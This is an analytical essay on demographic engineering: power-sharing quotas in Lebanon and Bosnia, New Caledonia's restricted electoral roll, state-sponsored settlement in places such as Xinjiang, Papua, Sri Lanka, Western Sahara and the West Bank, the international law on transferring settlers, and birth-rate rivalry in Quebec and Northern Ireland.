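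Lebanon was due to hold an election in May 2026, but parliament extended its own term by two years. In October a committee reopened the electoral law to consider ten proposals, and Libnanews' *Législatives : dix propositions, le vote des expatriés et l’ombre d’un nouveau report* (2026) raised the possibility of another postponement. The bills range from one in which each sect elects its own members to plans for abolishing political sectarianism, according to Ibrahim's *«القوات» لا تعرف ماذا تريد*, an article critical of the Lebanese Forces, a large Christian party. That party wants to settle the question of the weapons held by Hezbollah, the Shia armed movement, before discussing a new system. In late November, Ahmad Kabalan, a senior Shia cleric, called for a chamber elected on non-sectarian lines, while another, Ali al-Khatib, stressed Israel's withdrawal from Lebanese territory (Libnanews'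 *Accord de Taëf : le désaccord porte sur l’ordre des réformes* (2026)).

### Bosnia and the citizens outside the quotas

In Lebanon every seat in parliament belongs to a religious community, but in Bosnia and Herzegovina the quotas shut some citizens out of the presidency and the upper house. The Dayton agreement of 1995, which ended a war that had killed about 100,000 people, included a constitution that gave equal shares to three "constituent peoples", the Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. The presidency has a Bosniak and a Croat member from the Federation, one of the country's two parts, and a Serb member from the other, Republika Srpska. Each people also has five of the 15 seats in the upper house and can block laws that threaten its vital interests.

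In the 2013 census Bosniaks were about 50 per cent of the population, Serbs 31 per cent and Croats 15 per cent. The remaining 4 per cent, about 130,000 people who belonged to smaller groups or declared no affiliation, cannot hold any of these posts. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, took Bosnia to the European Court of Human Rights. The election commission had told Finci in writing that he could not stand for election because of his Jewish origin.

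In December 2009, in *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, the court ruled that this was discrimination. It accepted that the quotas had served to restore peace, but held that by then the three peoples could share power without excluding everyone else. One judge, Giovanni Bonello, objected that the court was endangering a settlement that had stopped a war. He did not think fourteen years of peace proved the danger had passed.

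Bosnia still used the same rules in its 2022 general election, because parties that benefit from them must agree to any change. The quotas also exclude some members of the three peoples. In 2016 Ilijaz Pilav, a Bosniak doctor who lives in Republika Srpska, won a similar case over the rule that only a Serb can stand for the presidency there.

Croat parties have the opposite complaint. Bosniaks far outnumber Croats in the Federation, and any voter there can vote for either the Bosniak or the Croat member of the presidency. Željko Komšić won the Croat seat four times between 2006 and 2022, mostly with Bosniak votes. As in Lebanon, the group a seat is reserved for may not get to choose who holds it.

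### New Caledonia's frozen electorate

New Caledonia, a French territory in the south-west Pacific, limited who could vote instead of reserving seats. France annexed it in 1853, and by the end of the 1960s the indigenous Kanak people were less than half of the population. Some of the later immigration was government policy. In 1972, during a nickel boom, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer wanted the government to encourage French citizens to move there. He wrote to a minister that, in the long run, only a majority of people from outside the Pacific would prevent nationalist demands.

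Fighting between supporters and opponents of independence killed dozens of people in New Caledonia in the 1980s. The Nouméa Accord of 1998 gave the territory more self-government and provided for up to three referendums on independence. It also restricted voting in the provincial elections that determine who sits in the territory's Congress. People who had settled by 1998 could vote, as could their children when they came of age, but later arrivals could not. Politicians disputed whether later arrivals could join the roll after ten years of residence, until France amended its constitution in 2007 to exclude them.

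Freezing the electorate stops later arrivals from reducing the incumbents' share of the vote, but the number of people without a vote keeps growing. In the earlier example of 5,000 settlers a year joining 100,000 incumbents, the incumbents keep 68 per cent of the votes indefinitely if the government closes the roll in year 10. If only people on the roll can pass on the vote, 22 per cent of residents are not on it ten years later, and more than half are not on it after 40 years. In New Caledonia, the share of French voters who were excluded rose from about 7 per cent in 1999 to 19 per cent in 2023.

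In New Caledonia, 57 per cent of voters rejected independence in 2018 and 53 per cent did so in 2020. Independence parties asked France to postpone the third referendum because Kanak communities were mourning people who had died of Covid-19. France refused, and the parties called for a boycott. In December 2021, 96.5 per cent voted against independence, but turnout fell from 86 per cent in 2020 to 44 per cent.

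The French government and parties loyal to France regarded the question as settled and wanted to reopen the roll. In May 2024 the National Assembly approved a constitutional amendment that would have let people vote in provincial elections after ten years' residence, adding about 25,000 voters. Independence supporters said it would reduce the Kanaks' influence before decolonisation was complete. Riots broke out during the debate, and fourteen people died. The damage exceeded €2 billion. The government then abandoned the amendment.

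In July 2025 negotiators signed an accord at Bougival, near Paris, that proposed a "State of New Caledonia" within France. The state would have its own nationality, and the voting roll would gradually open to people born there and to long-term residents. The main alliance of independence parties rejected the accord the next month. PINA's *Manoeuvring in Paris delays decision on New Caledonia elections* (2025) reported a further delay that October to provincial elections originally due in 2024.

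France finally held the elections on 28 June 2026 with a narrower change to the roll. On 20 May Parliament opened the roll to people born in New Caledonia, and the Constitutional Council upheld the law eight days later (Nouvelle-Calédonie La 1ère, *Élections provinciales 2026 en Nouvelle-Calédonie : où les 10 575 natifs vont-ils voter ?*, 2026). In the end 10,519 people joined this way (Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes, *Provinciales : ces natifs qui votent pour la première fois*, 2026). They made up 5.5 per cent of the final total of 192,584 (Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes, *Provinciales : 192 584 électeurs inscrits sur la liste électorale spéciale*, 2026).

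Seats in the territory's Congress are also divided among the provinces by a fixed rule, which favours the two provinces where Kanaks are the majority. The South province, where most Europeans live, had 127,474 voters for its 32 seats, or about 3,980 per seat, compared with about 2,870 in the North and about 3,160 in the Loyalty Islands. Admitting new voters to the roll does not change the number of seats each province has.

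### Equal votes or a protected share

Fixed shares and closed rolls protect a group whose share of the population is falling, but both deny some people an equal vote. The best argument for them is that a headcount is fair only if nobody has manipulated who is present to be counted. A government that can move people into a territory and then let the majority decide can choose the result in advance, and Messmer's letter shows that he thought about New Caledonia this way as French prime minister. Proposals to cap the votes of AI systems draw on the same argument, since these systems can be copied at will. Independence and the loss of an official language are also hard to reverse, so a group that loses a vote on either may never get another chance. In Lebanon and Bosnia, the armed parties might not have stopped fighting without guaranteed shares.

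The best argument against these rules is that they hold individuals responsible for what their parents or a sponsor did. Someone born in Nouméa in 2000 to parents who had arrived the year before went to school and paid taxes there, but could not help choose the local government until 2026. Group quotas also require the state to decide who belongs to which group, and people who fit none of them, like Finci, lose the right to stand for office. The rules are hard to remove once the reason for them has passed, because the people they favour usually have a veto.

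A path to full membership reduces the harm to individuals, and it has helped shrink the excluded group in Latvia and Estonia. But large-scale immigration to both countries had stopped by the time they wrote their rules, so each person who naturalised left fewer outside. People were still moving to New Caledonia after 1998, and a path open to all of them would have given them the influence that the accord was designed to deny them. The 2026 law gives a vote in provincial elections to people born in the territory, who never chose to settle there, but those who moved there after 1998 still cannot vote in these elections, however long they have stayed.

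## State-sponsored migration to change regional majorities since 1945

France encouraged migration to New Caledonia partly to keep supporters of independence in the minority. Since 1945 several governments have gone much further, moving hundreds of thousands of people from their country's largest ethnic group into regions where most people belonged to another group. In *Sons of the Soil, Migrants, and Civil War*, Fearon and Laitin (2013) argue that these governments wanted to secure border regions and reward poor supporters with land, and sometimes also expected the newcomers to make the land more productive.

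### How governments get people to move

The simplest offer a government can make to settlers is a farm, often on unregistered land that it treats as its own. In 1919 the American administration of the Philippines took control of all public land, which included the ancestral land of the Moros, the Muslim peoples of Mindanao. Christians could then buy 24 hectares each, but Muslims could buy only ten. The Moros had once been the majority on the island, but by 1980 they were about 23 per cent of its population.

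Dams and irrigation create new farmland that the government can hand out, and they may also flood the fields of people already living there. In 1963 Pakistan finished a dam at Kaptai, in the Chittagong Hill Tracts of what is now Bangladesh. It displaced about 100,000 people from the hill tribes, 60,000 of whom received no compensation. The next year Pakistan abolished the special status that had kept outsiders from settling in the Hill Tracts without a permit. Bangladesh later promised land and money to Bengalis who moved in, and about 400,000 did.

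State farms suit settlers who would struggle alone, because the farm pays them and runs its own schools and clinics. Garrisons bring soldiers and their families and protect the farms. In richer countries few people want to farm a remote frontier, so governments offer higher salaries for public employees, tax cuts, or cheap houses within commuting distance of a city.

Sponsors do not have to pay for everyone to move, because early migrants make it cheaper for friends and relatives to follow. Sponsors may also find the migration hard to stop. From 1920, British officials in Assam, in north-east India, drew lines to keep Bengali farmers out of some tribal areas, but the farmers moved to the plains instead.

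### Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in China's far north-west, was about 30 per cent Han, China's majority ethnic group, in the early 1800s, according to *Demographics and Development in Xinjiang after 1949* (Toops, 2004). Wars and rebellions later reduced that share. By the first Communist census, in 1953, the Han were 6 per cent of the population and the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language, were three quarters.

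| Census | Total population | Han | Uyghur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 4.87 million | 6% | 75% |
| 1990 | 15.2 million | 37.5% | 47% |
| 2000 | 18.5 million | 40.6% | 45.2% |
| 2010 | 21.8 million | 40.1% | 45.8% |
| 2020 | 25.9 million | 42.2% | 45.0% |

In Xinjiang, the number of Uyghurs roughly tripled between 1953 and 2020, while the number of Han rose from about 300,000 to 10.9 million. Uyghurs lost their majority without the Han gaining one. Most of the change came before 1980. The Han share had reached 42 per cent in 1978, according to a history by Adeeb Khalid quoted in Marginal Revolution's *China fact of the day* (2021). It then fell as people the government had sent to Xinjiang went home, and officials at the time expected it to drop to 25 per cent by 2030.

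That forecast was wrong because Han people began arriving again, many for work. From 2010 to 2020 the Han population grew by 25 per cent and the Uyghur population by 16 per cent, according to South China Morning Post's *China census*. The government's *Xinjiang Population Dynamics and Data* (China Daily, 2021) counted 3.39 million people in 2020 who had moved to Xinjiang from other parts of China. If all of them were Han, the Han share of the population without them would have been about a third. The Uyghur share also depends on births, which the authorities have sharply reduced since 2017.

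The government organised much of the early migration through the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, which it founded in 1954 from demobilised soldiers, including some who had fought for the defeated Nationalists. The Corps runs farms, factories and whole towns, and has its own militia. According to a 2003 white paper that Bao (2018) quotes, it handles "its own administrative and judicial affairs" on its land. About four fifths of the Han who moved to Xinjiang under Mao joined one of its units. According to People's Daily's *White paper* (2014), 375,400 of its people, or 13.9 per cent, belonged to ethnic minorities in 2014, which implies a total of about 2.7 million. The Han share of its population was more than twice that of the surrounding region.

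The government says the Corps exists to "cultivate and guard the border areas" (State Council Information Office, *The History and Development of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps*), and that it has turned desert into farmland and promoted unity among ethnic groups. It presents the wider migration as a response by educated and young people to its call to develop the border regions, and does not say that it aimed to change who was in the majority. But leaked speeches from 2014, which the *New York Times* reported in 2019 and Erickson (2021) quotes, show that President Xi Jinping set a long-term goal of attracting more Han settlers to southern Xinjiang, where Uyghurs were close to 90 per cent of the population. Party leaders ordered the Corps to speed up the work.

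Security explains much of the timing, as McNamee's theory of colonisation predicts. He and Anna Zhang, another political scientist, studied migration in China after its 1959 split with the Soviet Union. They compared the change in migration to the four provinces on the Soviet border with the change in the other 25 over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out the effect of anything that influenced all provinces equally. The split raised migration to each border province by an additional 6 to 15 per cent and added roughly 300,000 people to its population.

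Within Xinjiang, the Han share of a county rose by about 7 per cent of its previous level on average, and by 14 per cent in the northern counties where no mountains separated China from the Soviet Union. The Corps also settled more people in counties with more ethnic Russians, whose numbers in Xinjiang fell by about half. Uyghur and Kazakh numbers did not fall in the same way. When about 75,000 Uyghurs and Kazakhs fled to the Soviet Union in 1962, China closed the border to keep others in. The Soviet Union also moved Russians to its side of the border. Migration to China's border provinces fell when relations improved after 1982.

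The main difficulty is that the Sino-Soviet split coincided with the Great Leap Forward, whose famine drove many people to move. McNamee and Zhang answer that the official figures left out famine migrants, and that the famine cannot explain the drop after 1982. Only four provinces bordered the Soviet Union, so the province-level estimates are less certain than the county-level ones. Their study is good evidence that fear of a foreign rival determined when and where China sent settlers, but it does not measure whether officials also wanted to outnumber the Uyghurs.

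Settlement did not bring the stability the government wanted. Uyghur militants attacked police and civilians from the 1990s. In 2009, riots in the regional capital, Ürümqi, killed almost 200 people, most of them Han. From 2017 the authorities detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims. China says it ran vocational centres to prevent terrorism, while the UN human rights office said in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

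### Indonesia's transmigration programme

Dutch officials began moving farmers from crowded Java to other islands in 1905, and independent Indonesia continued the policy under the name transmigration. A family typically received free passage, a house, about two hectares of land and food for the first year. The stated aims were to relieve poverty on Java and Bali, grow more food and unite the country. In 1985 the minister in charge said that separate ethnic groups would eventually disappear through integration.

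The programme peaked in the 1980s, when the government, with World Bank support, relocated two million people to hundreds of new villages. Bazzi, Gaduh and colleagues (2019), in *Unity in Diversity*, used these villages to study what happens when people of different ethnic groups live together. The government expanded the programme so quickly that it often filled a village with whoever was ready to leave when the site opened. The ethnic mix therefore depended largely on chance, so researchers can compare villages without worrying much that friendlier people chose the more diverse ones.

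Villages with many small ethnic groups integrated more. Residents were more likely to speak Indonesian, the national language, at home, to marry outside their group and to give their children names that did not signal ethnicity. In villages with a few large groups, people became more attached to their own group, and ethnic conflict was more common. Both effects were weaker where groups lived on separate streets.

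Two standard measures show how different these villages are. Fractionalisation is the chance that two randomly chosen residents belong to different groups. Polarisation is highest when there are two groups of equal size. If a group's share is *s*, fractionalisation is one minus the sum of *s*², and polarisation is four times the sum of *s*²(1 − *s*). A village with ten equal groups has a fractionalisation of 0.9 and a polarisation of 0.36, while a village split evenly between two groups scores 0.5 and 1. People in the first village can't get much done without dealing with other groups, but in the second each group is large enough to manage alone and to be feared by the other.

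This is encouraging for a government that mixes people from many places, but most people in these villages were newcomers, so only a few had lost land to their neighbours. Where migrants compete with existing residents, they are more likely to form two large opposing blocs. In 2001 Dayaks in Central Kalimantan killed about 500 people from the island of Madura and drove out about 100,000, although many Madurese had arrived without government help.

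Papua, the western half of New Guinea, looks more like the polarised villages. Indonesia took over the former Dutch territory in 1963. In 1969 about 1,000 delegates, whom Indonesian officials had largely chosen, voted unanimously to stay in Indonesia, and the United Nations took note of the result. Papuans made up about 96 per cent of the population in the early 1970s and about two thirds in the 2010 census. Fearon and Laitin cite an earlier estimate of 770,000 migrants among 1.8 million people, which now looks too high. The government had sponsored only about 300,000 people, so most newcomers and their descendants were there for other reasons, such as trade or jobs in the towns. If Papuans and newcomers each acted as one bloc, a split of two thirds to one third would give a polarisation of 0.89. In practice Papuans speak more than 200 languages and often disagree, but an insurgency for independence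 has continued since the 1960s.

President Joko Widodo said in 2015 that the government would stop sending transmigrants to Papua. In October 2024 his successor, Prabowo Subianto, gave transmigration its own ministry again, and Papuan students and churches protested. The new minister replied that the programme in Papua would improve existing sites for the people already there. The government, with help from the army, is also clearing land for rice and sugar around Merauke, in the south. It says the country needs to grow its own food and fuel. Papuans were already little more than a third of the population of Merauke district in 2010, so they doubt that most of the jobs will go to them.

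### When settlement led to war

Fearon and Laitin examined 139 civil wars that began between 1945 and 2008 and found that 31 of them, or 22 per cent, involved conflict between a minority that regarded a region as its homeland and recent migrants from elsewhere in the country. They call these "sons of the soil" wars. Sixteen were in Asia, where densely populated river plains often border thinly populated hills that belong to other peoples. Their median length was about 15 years, compared with seven for other civil wars, and their median death toll was 11,000, compared with 20,000.

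The wars tend to follow similar steps. Migrants arrive, and a theft, an assault or a rumour leads to fighting between young men from each group. When the local police fail to stop it, the government sends in the army. If the soldiers protect the migrants, incumbents attack the soldiers, who cannot tell rebels from other residents and retaliate against both. More incumbents then join the rebels.

When the government sides with existing residents, migrants may suffer badly, but they seldom start a civil war. They usually have no hills to hide in and few long-standing ties with their neighbours, and many can go back home. According to the same work, the Soviet authorities supported the Kyrgyz against Uzbek migrants in Osh in 1990, and the result was pogroms but no rebellion. Settlers who need an army to protect them are also less free to defy their sponsor than the Americans in Texas were.

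From 1949, Sri Lanka's government settled landless farmers on newly irrigated land in the mainly Tamil east. Settlers from the Sinhalese majority received the better plots. S. J. V. Chelvanayakam, a Tamil leader, warned that year that the settlement program was more dangerous to Tamils than the plan to make Sinhala the official language. Riots in the settlement areas killed between 20 and 200 people in 1956. The government later built military camps there and, in the mid-1980s, planned to settle 30,000 Sinhalese in the north and arm their communities with rifles and machine guns. The civil war that began in 1983 killed at least 80,000 people before the army defeated the Tamil Tigers in 2009.

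Settlement was only one cause of Sri Lanka's civil war. The Tamil Tigers' main base was Jaffna, in the north, where few Sinhalese had settled, and Tamils also resented limits on their access to jobs and the law that made Sinhala the sole official language. Anti-Tamil mobs killed hundreds of people in 1983, after which India armed Tamil groups. Fearon and Laitin argue convincingly that settlement kept the violence going, because it put soldiers and armed civilians in places that Tamils regarded as their own.

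They cannot tell from their list of wars how often settlement leads to war, because the list leaves out settlements that stayed peaceful. They partly fill the gap with a separate database of minorities. Of 49 indigenous groups that had a regional base and faced competition for land, 47 per cent had some members in a guerrilla campaign after 1980, compared with 30 per cent of similar groups without such competition. Both figures are probably too high, because the database over-represents groups already at risk. Causation may also run both ways, since a group that is about to rebel may attract more settlers.

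The two sides could avoid war through a bargain in which the government limits migration or pays the incumbents to accept it. But each year of migration leaves the incumbents weaker and so less able to punish a broken promise. Because they know this, they have a reason to fight before the balance changes. Åland's restrictions work partly because its parliament has to agree to any change, whereas few minorities in Fearon and Laitin's list had a veto that their government respected.

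Thailand moved about 100,000 Buddhists to its mostly Malay-Muslim south after 1961, but it also gave Malays good schools, offered amnesties to militants and removed officials who had provoked local people. The region was fairly quiet in the 1980s and 1990s. Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra then dismantled much of this system, and the insurgency revived in 2004.

Settlers can become violent if a change of government threatens their land. After Rwanda's independence in 1962, its Hutu rulers moved about 450,000 Hutus to border regions and to areas where many Tutsis had lived, partly as a defence against Tutsi militias abroad. In *Mass Resettlement and Political Violence*, McNamee (2018) argues that these settlers had the most to lose when a Tutsi-led army invaded in 1990 and demanded that Tutsi refugees be allowed to return. To test this, he used a regression discontinuity, which compares villages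 just inside the boundary of a resettlement scheme with villages just outside it, because villages that close together should be alike in most other ways.

Courts later prosecuted about 160 more people per resettled village for taking part in the 1994 genocide, or 3.3 per cent of an average village's population. No fighting is recorded in the resettled areas in 1959–62, before the resettlement, so the government had not simply chosen places that were already violent. But the estimate rests mainly on about 55 resettled villages. Prosecutions also depend on who survived to accuse their neighbours, although the result changes little when McNamee allows for the number of survivors. The study therefore supports the claim that more settlers joined in the killing, but not that resettlement made the killing more complete, because the share of Tutsis who died was no higher in the resettled villages.

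### Western Sahara

Morocco and Mauritania both claimed Western Sahara when Spain prepared to leave it in 1975. On 16 October the International Court of Justice advised that some of the territory's tribes had once had ties of allegiance to the Moroccan sultan, but that these ties did not amount to sovereignty. It said the people should decide their own future. King Hassan II announced the same day that 350,000 Moroccans would march into the territory. They crossed the border on 6 November, unarmed and carrying Korans and flags, and went home within days. Moroccan troops had already entered further east. On 14 November Spain agreed to hand the administration to Morocco and Mauritania.

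The Green March was a demonstration, and settlement came afterwards. Tens of thousands of Sahrawis, the indigenous people of Western Sahara, fled to Algeria as Moroccan forces advanced. Mauritania withdrew from the territory in 1979, and the Polisario Front, the Sahrawi independence movement, fought Morocco until a ceasefire in 1991. Morocco has offered people who live in the territory higher public salaries, tax exemptions and subsidised food and fuel, and has built ports, roads and housing there. It says it is developing provinces that Spain had taken from it.

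The 1991 ceasefire in Western Sahara provided for a referendum on independence, but Morocco and the Polisario Front disagreed about who could vote. Polisario wanted to use the 1974 Spanish census, which had counted about 74,000 Sahrawis. Morocco said the census left out many people with roots in the territory, and moved tens of thousands of people into camps there to register. By 2000 UN officials had interviewed about 198,000 applicants and accepted 86,000. Rejected applicants, most of them sponsored by Morocco, lodged about 130,000 appeals, and the referendum never took place.

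Morocco's 2024 census counted more than 600,000 people in Western Sahara, but Morocco did not publish how many were Sahrawi. If the 74,000 Sahrawis Spain counted there in 1974 had grown by a rapid 3 per cent a year, they would have numbered about 320,000 in 2024. About 170,000 people live in the refugee camps in Algeria, which would leave 150,000 in the territory, or roughly a quarter of its population. The true share could be higher, because the Spanish count missed some nomads and because some of the settlers are Sahrawis from southern Morocco. A referendum among everyone who lives there now would probably favour Morocco.

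In 2024 the European Union's highest court annulled the approval of trade deals that covered Western Sahara, partly because EU officials had consulted the territory's current inhabitants instead of getting the consent of its people, many of whom live elsewhere. Governments, however, have moved toward accepting Morocco's claim. The United States recognised Moroccan sovereignty in 2020, and in October 2025 the UN Security Council endorsed Morocco's plan for autonomy under Moroccan rule as the basis for negotiations. Polisario still demands a vote that includes independence as an option.

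### The West Bank

Israel captured the West Bank from Jordan in the 1967 war. Its first settlements there were mostly along the Jordan valley, where the government wanted a line of defence. Religious nationalists, who regard the area as the biblical land of Israel, pressed for settlements in the hills near Palestinian towns, and after 1977 governments led by the Likud party supported them. In 1978 Matityahu Drobles of the World Zionist Organization drew up a settlement plan, which he later revised, that was unusually explicit about numbers and geography. He wrote that settlements between Arab towns would make it hard for the towns' residents to form a continuous territory.

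Land law made Israel's settlement of the West Bank possible. In 1979 Israel's Supreme Court ordered the removal of a settlement on private Palestinian land because the army had seized the land for political rather than military reasons. The government then relied on an Ottoman law of 1858 that let the state reclaim land left uncultivated for long enough. Officials declared large areas to be state land and gave settlements most of the land they allocated. Palestinian farmers could object, but many had no registered title because Israel had stopped land registration in 1968.

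About 1,200 Israelis lived in West Bank settlements in 1972, 112,000 in 1993 and just over 500,000 in 2023. About 230,000 more live in East Jerusalem, which Israel annexed. Many moved for cheap, government-subsidised homes close to jobs in Jerusalem and Tel Aviv. Nearly a third of the settlers outside East Jerusalem live in two ultra-Orthodox towns, and most recent growth has come from births. By the lower estimates, about 3 million Palestinians live in the West Bank, including East Jerusalem, so Israelis are at most a fifth of the population. But in Area C, the 60 per cent of the West Bank that Israel administers directly, Israelis outnumber Palestinians.

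Israeli governments have accelerated settlement since the end of 2022. In August 2025 a planning committee approved about 3,400 homes in E1, an area east of Jerusalem whose development would largely cut the northern West Bank off from the south. By December 2025 the cabinet had approved 69 new settlements in three years, some of them outposts that settlers had built without permission. In February 2026 the government decided to make it easier for Israelis to buy West Bank land and to resume registering title in Area C. It says registration will settle disputes and counter unauthorised registration by the Palestinian Authority. Palestinians fear that families without complete documents will lose their land to the state, as many Māori did when a court decided their titles.

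Supporters of the settlements say that Jews have a historic right to live there, that Israel needs the high ground for its defence and that a Palestinian state would be a base for attacks, especially since Hamas killed about 1,200 people in October 2023. Palestinians and most governments say the settlements exist to prevent such a state. The UN humanitarian office recorded more than 1,800 settler attacks that caused casualties or damage in 2025, the most since it began counting in 2006. Violence and restrictions have driven dozens of herding communities from their land. Palestinians have also killed many settlers, including children.

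### What international law forbids

The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime for an occupier to move its own civilians into occupied territory. Article 49(6) of the Fourth Geneva Convention already banned this, and the statute adds the words "directly or indirectly" so that a government cannot escape liability by offering subsidies instead of giving orders. Israel voted against the statute, partly because of this clause, and has not joined the court. Palestine joined in 2015, and in 2021 the court's judges ruled that its jurisdiction covers the West Bank and East Jerusalem. The court has not publicly charged anyone with transferring settlers.

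On 19 July 2024 the International Court of Justice advised, by 11 votes to 4, that Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territory is unlawful and must end as rapidly as possible. It also said, by 14 votes to 1, that Israel must stop all new settlement and evacuate the settlers. The court rejected the view that Article 49(6) of the Fourth Geneva Convention applies only to forced movement, citing Israel's incentives to people and businesses, its legalisation of outposts and its building of roads and services. Herbert Hansell, the US State Department's legal adviser, had reached much the same conclusion in 1978.

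Israel rejects the opinion, which is not binding. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu replied that the Jewish people are "not occupiers in their own land". His government argues that the question put to the court was biased, that the court ignored Israel's security, and that the Oslo accords of the 1990s left settlements to negotiation. Julia Sebutinde, the judge who voted against every finding on Israel's conduct, agreed that only negotiation could resolve the conflict, and thought the court had not examined Israel's territorial claims. The argument for negotiating an end to the conflict has some force, but it does not explain why Israel may add settlers while talks are stalled. In September 2024 the UN General Assembly called on Israel to withdraw within a year, but Israel did not do so.

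All these rules apply only to occupied territory. Morocco denies that it is an occupying power in Western Sahara, and many governments avoid calling it one, which is one reason Article 49(6) has had less influence there than in the West Bank. The article does not apply to migration within a state's recognised borders, so China can settle Han people in Xinjiang, and Sri Lanka could settle Sinhalese in Tamil areas, without breaching it. It covers the Soviet migration to Latvia and Estonia only if the Soviet Union was occupying them, as both countries maintain.

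Indonesia sent transmigrants to both Papua and East Timor, which it invaded in 1975. The United Nations never accepted the annexation of East Timor, so the ban on an occupying power settling its own civilians in occupied territory applied there. It did not apply in Papua, because the United Nations had accepted the 1969 vote for Indonesian rule. This difference also determined who could vote. Only people born in East Timor, their children and their spouses could vote in the 1999 referendum on its future, which excluded most transmigrants. In that referendum, 78.5 per cent rejected Indonesia's offer of autonomy, while Papuans have had no such referendum.

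Human rights law applies inside a state's borders, but it gives existing residents little protection against settlement itself. Under the 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, states should prevent forced transfers that undermine indigenous peoples' rights, but the declaration is not binding, and most settlers move by choice. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds its members, guarantees everyone lawfully in a country the freedom to choose where to live in it, with limited exceptions. Domestic courts may take the same view. In 1969 India's Supreme Court struck down a rule that reserved government jobs in the Telangana region for long-term residents, and more violence followed.

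## Birth rates as a strategy in ethnic and religious competition

A group that cannot bring in settlers can still gain on its neighbours by having more children. Groups with larger families are usually just poorer, more rural or more religious, and nobody intends a political result, though politicians often see a rival group's large families as a plan. Sometimes leaders do urge their followers to have more children to outnumber a rival, and some states reward births in one group or prevent them in another. Only these deliberate efforts count as demographic engineering.

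The title of political scientist Monica Duffy Toft's *Wombfare* (2021) refers to the use of fertility as "a political weapon to defeat rival ethnic and religious ...". She argues that differences in groups' growth rates can lead to state collapse and war. Her cases include Lebanon, Israel and Palestine, and the Mormons in the United States. Intent is hard to prove because few parents say they had a fourth child for political reasons. A better test is whether birth rates change with leaders' appeals or with schooling, income and religious practice.

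### French Canada

About 70,000 French-speaking settlers lived in Canada when France ceded it to Britain in 1763. Few French immigrants came afterwards, while English speakers arrived in large numbers. Yet people of French origin made up 31 per cent of Canadians in 1871 and still 30 per cent in 1961, when they numbered about 5.5 million. Their numbers grew by over 2 per cent a year for two centuries, almost entirely through births, even though about 900,000 people left Quebec for the United States between 1840 and 1930.

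French Canadians called their high birth rate *la revanche des berceaux*, the revenge of the cradles. Louis Lalande, a Jesuit priest, popularised the phrase in 1918, and Catholic clergy pressed couples to have large families. But French settlers had married young and had many children even before the British conquest, so the slogan gave a political meaning to an existing pattern.

Quebec's birth rate then fell from about four children per woman in the late 1950s to fewer than 2.1 (the level that keeps a population stable) by the early 1970s, and to about 1.4 in 1987. The provincial government had taken over schools and hospitals from the Church in the 1960s, church attendance had fallen steeply, and women had gained the pill and better access to education and paid work. Quebec's share of Canada's population fell from 28 per cent in 1971 to about 22 per cent today.

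Quebec's separatist movement was strongest after births fell. A separatist party first won office in 1976, and a referendum on sovereignty failed by about one percentage point in 1995. From 1977 the province sent most immigrants' children to French-language schools, which added French speakers without a rise in births. Earlier births still mattered because they had kept French speakers at about 80 per cent of Quebec's population, and that majority controlled a provincial government with real powers.

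### Northern Ireland

The partition of Ireland in 1921 gave Protestants, most of whom wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, a majority of about two to one in the north. Catholics there had larger families. Coleman (1999), in *Demography and Migration in Ireland, North and South*, gives rates of 4.6 children per Catholic woman and 3.0 per Protestant woman in 1961, and 4.1 and 2.8 in 1971.

The Protestant majority held for decades because Catholics also emigrated more. They were about a third of the population but made up an estimated 60 per cent of emigrants until 1961, partly because unionist employers and councils discriminated against them in jobs and housing. Their share of emigrants later fell to about half, and their share of the population began to rise faster.

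| Census | Catholic background | Protestant background | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 43.8% | 53.1% | 3.1% |
| 2011 | 45.1% | 48.4% | 6.5% |
| 2021 | 45.7% | 43.5% | 10.8% |

According to FactCheckNI's *Demographics of NI*, in 2021 people of Catholic background in Northern Ireland outnumbered those of Protestant background for the first time, by 869,753 to 827,545. But the Catholic share of the population had risen by only two percentage points in twenty years, while the Protestant share had fallen by nearly ten. The number of people from neither background grew by about 153,000 over the same period, more than the number of Catholics did.

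Some evidence suggests that rivalry kept Catholic families in Northern Ireland large. Coleman reports that researchers regard the "minority status effect" on Catholic births there as exceptional among Catholic populations. *Fertility and Population in Ireland, North and South* reports that by the 1980s the gap between Catholic and other birth rates had almost disappeared in the Republic, where Catholics were the majority, but had narrowed and persisted in Northern Ireland.

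Later data suggest that religious belief explains the difference in birth rates better than rivalry does. *Religion and Fertility in Contemporary Northern Ireland* (McGregor and McKee, 2016) followed 108,000 women from 1997 to 2007. Catholic women were about 4 per cent more likely than Protestant women to have a baby, after allowing for age and other differences. Women who had given up either religion had quite different fertility from believers of the same background, so the researchers rejected community background as the explanation. If Catholics had been having children to outnumber Protestants, lapsed Catholics, many of whom share the same politics, would probably have done so too.

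### What the 2021 census changed

In 2022 Sinn Féin, which wants a united Ireland, became the largest party in the Northern Ireland Assembly, and in 2024 Michelle O'Neill became the first nationalist First Minister. But her unionist deputy has equal powers, and the most important decisions need support from both sides. The combined vote for parties that favour unity has not grown since 1998, according to the University of Liverpool's *Northern Ireland Attitudinal Survey* (2025). The survey predicted that these parties would win 37.1 per cent of the vote and unionist parties 41.6 per cent.

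Northern Ireland can leave the United Kingdom only if a majority votes to do so. Under the 1998 Belfast Agreement, the British government's Northern Ireland secretary alone decides whether to call that vote (The Irish Times, *When is the time to trigger a Border poll?*, 2026), and must call it if a majority for unity seems likely.

Surveys disagree widely about how close that is. *What the NI Life & Times Survey can tell us* (Hayward and Rosher, 2026) reports that 45 per cent would vote to stay in the UK and 36 per cent for unity in 2025, compared with 55 and 22 per cent in 2017. A LucidTalk poll in November 2026 put the gap at only four points, according to a press report quoted in *Polling on Northern Ireland leaving the UK. An unbreakable Union?* (WorldbyStorm, 2026). But in May the University of Liverpool found 61.4 per cent for staying and 35.8 per cent for unity (UnHerd, 2026). These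 polls use different samples, so the trend within each series is more informative than any single gap, but the trends also conflict. Support for unity fell by nearly five points in a year in the Liverpool series, while it rose by three points in LucidTalk's after early 2024, according to *Gradual growth in Irish unity support* (Slugger O'Toole, 2026).

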